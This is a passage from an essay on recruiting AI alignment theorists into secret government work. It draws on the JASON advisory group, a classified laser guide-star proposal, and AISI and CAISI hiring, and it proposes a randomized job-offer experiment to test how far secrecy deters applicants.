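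But the physicists were recruiting each other during a world war and feared Germany would build the bomb first. Alignment theorists may feel less urgency, or may think a government project would add to the danger. They also have alternatives that few physicists had in 1943, such as Resolution, which intends to pay mathematicians and computer scientists well to work on the same questions.

### JASON

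An academic can also do secret work without leaving a university. JASON, a group of scientists formed in 1960, advises the US government, mainly on defence. Members hold security clearances, keep their academic posts and do much of their work together over the summer. They choose new members themselves. When the Pentagon's research agency DARPA tried to add members it had chosen in 2002, the group refused. DARPA stopped funding JASON, but another part of the Pentagon took over the funding.

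This arrangement would suit theorists who fear losing a university career or having officials pick their colleagues. But 12 theorists each working seven weeks a year would contribute only 84 weeks in total, less than two full-time researchers would. The group could criticise a secret team's proposals but would struggle to develop a theory that needed years of continuous work.

Members must also keep their secret results out of their public research. In 1982 the physicist Will Happer, a member of JASON, proposed using a laser to create an artificial star high in the atmosphere. A telescope could measure how the air blurred the star's light and use that to correct its images. Astronomers could have used the idea, but it remained classified until 1991, even though two French astronomers independently published a similar proposal in 1985. An alignment theorist on such a panel could keep a university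 post but be unable to tell colleagues about their best idea for years.

A university post also does not protect members from the politics of the work. After the Pentagon Papers revealed in 1971 that members of JASON had helped design a barrier of electronic sensors in Vietnam, protesters confronted some of them at their universities and homes. Academics still continued to join the group. Part-time secret work can evidently attract good scientists for decades, though alignment theory is a much smaller field than physics and can supply far fewer volunteers.

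### Researchers who never applied

The careers of Irving, Christiano and Burns don't show what share of theorists would accept a government post. People who take such posts often explain why in public, but people who ignore a job advertisement seldom do. Suppose AISI advertised two posts for theorists, received six applications and hired two people. Outsiders would see two acceptances and no refusals, whether only six theorists in the world were willing to apply or sixty were willing but most had missed the advertisement.

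The shortage of theorists in the American government is equally hard to interpret, because the government has offered them so few jobs. If CAISI spent its entire $10 million on staff at $250,000 each, it could employ only 40 people, and it needs most of them to test models. A theorist who has never worked there may never have seen a suitable post. AISI's open grants attracted more than 800 applications, so many researchers will take government money for alignment work, but those applicants could keep their jobs and did not have to accept secrecy.

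Recruiters could get better evidence by listing, say, 40 leading theorists before approaching any of them. They could offer 20 of them a post with freedom to publish and the other 20 the same post with prepublication review. If 10 in the first group accepted and only four in the second, secrecy would be a likely reason for the difference. If four in each group accepted, the main obstacle would probably be something else, such as location or distrust of the administration. With so few people, a small difference could easily be due to chance.

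The offers would have to be real, because researchers answering a questionnaire can misjudge how a job would affect their work. Before he joined AISI, Irving expected to lose most of his opportunities for technical safety research, and he would have reported this as a serious drawback. He later decided he had been mistaken. Theorists asked about a secret project could also overestimate a drawback, or they could underestimate how much they would miss arguing openly about an unfinished proof.
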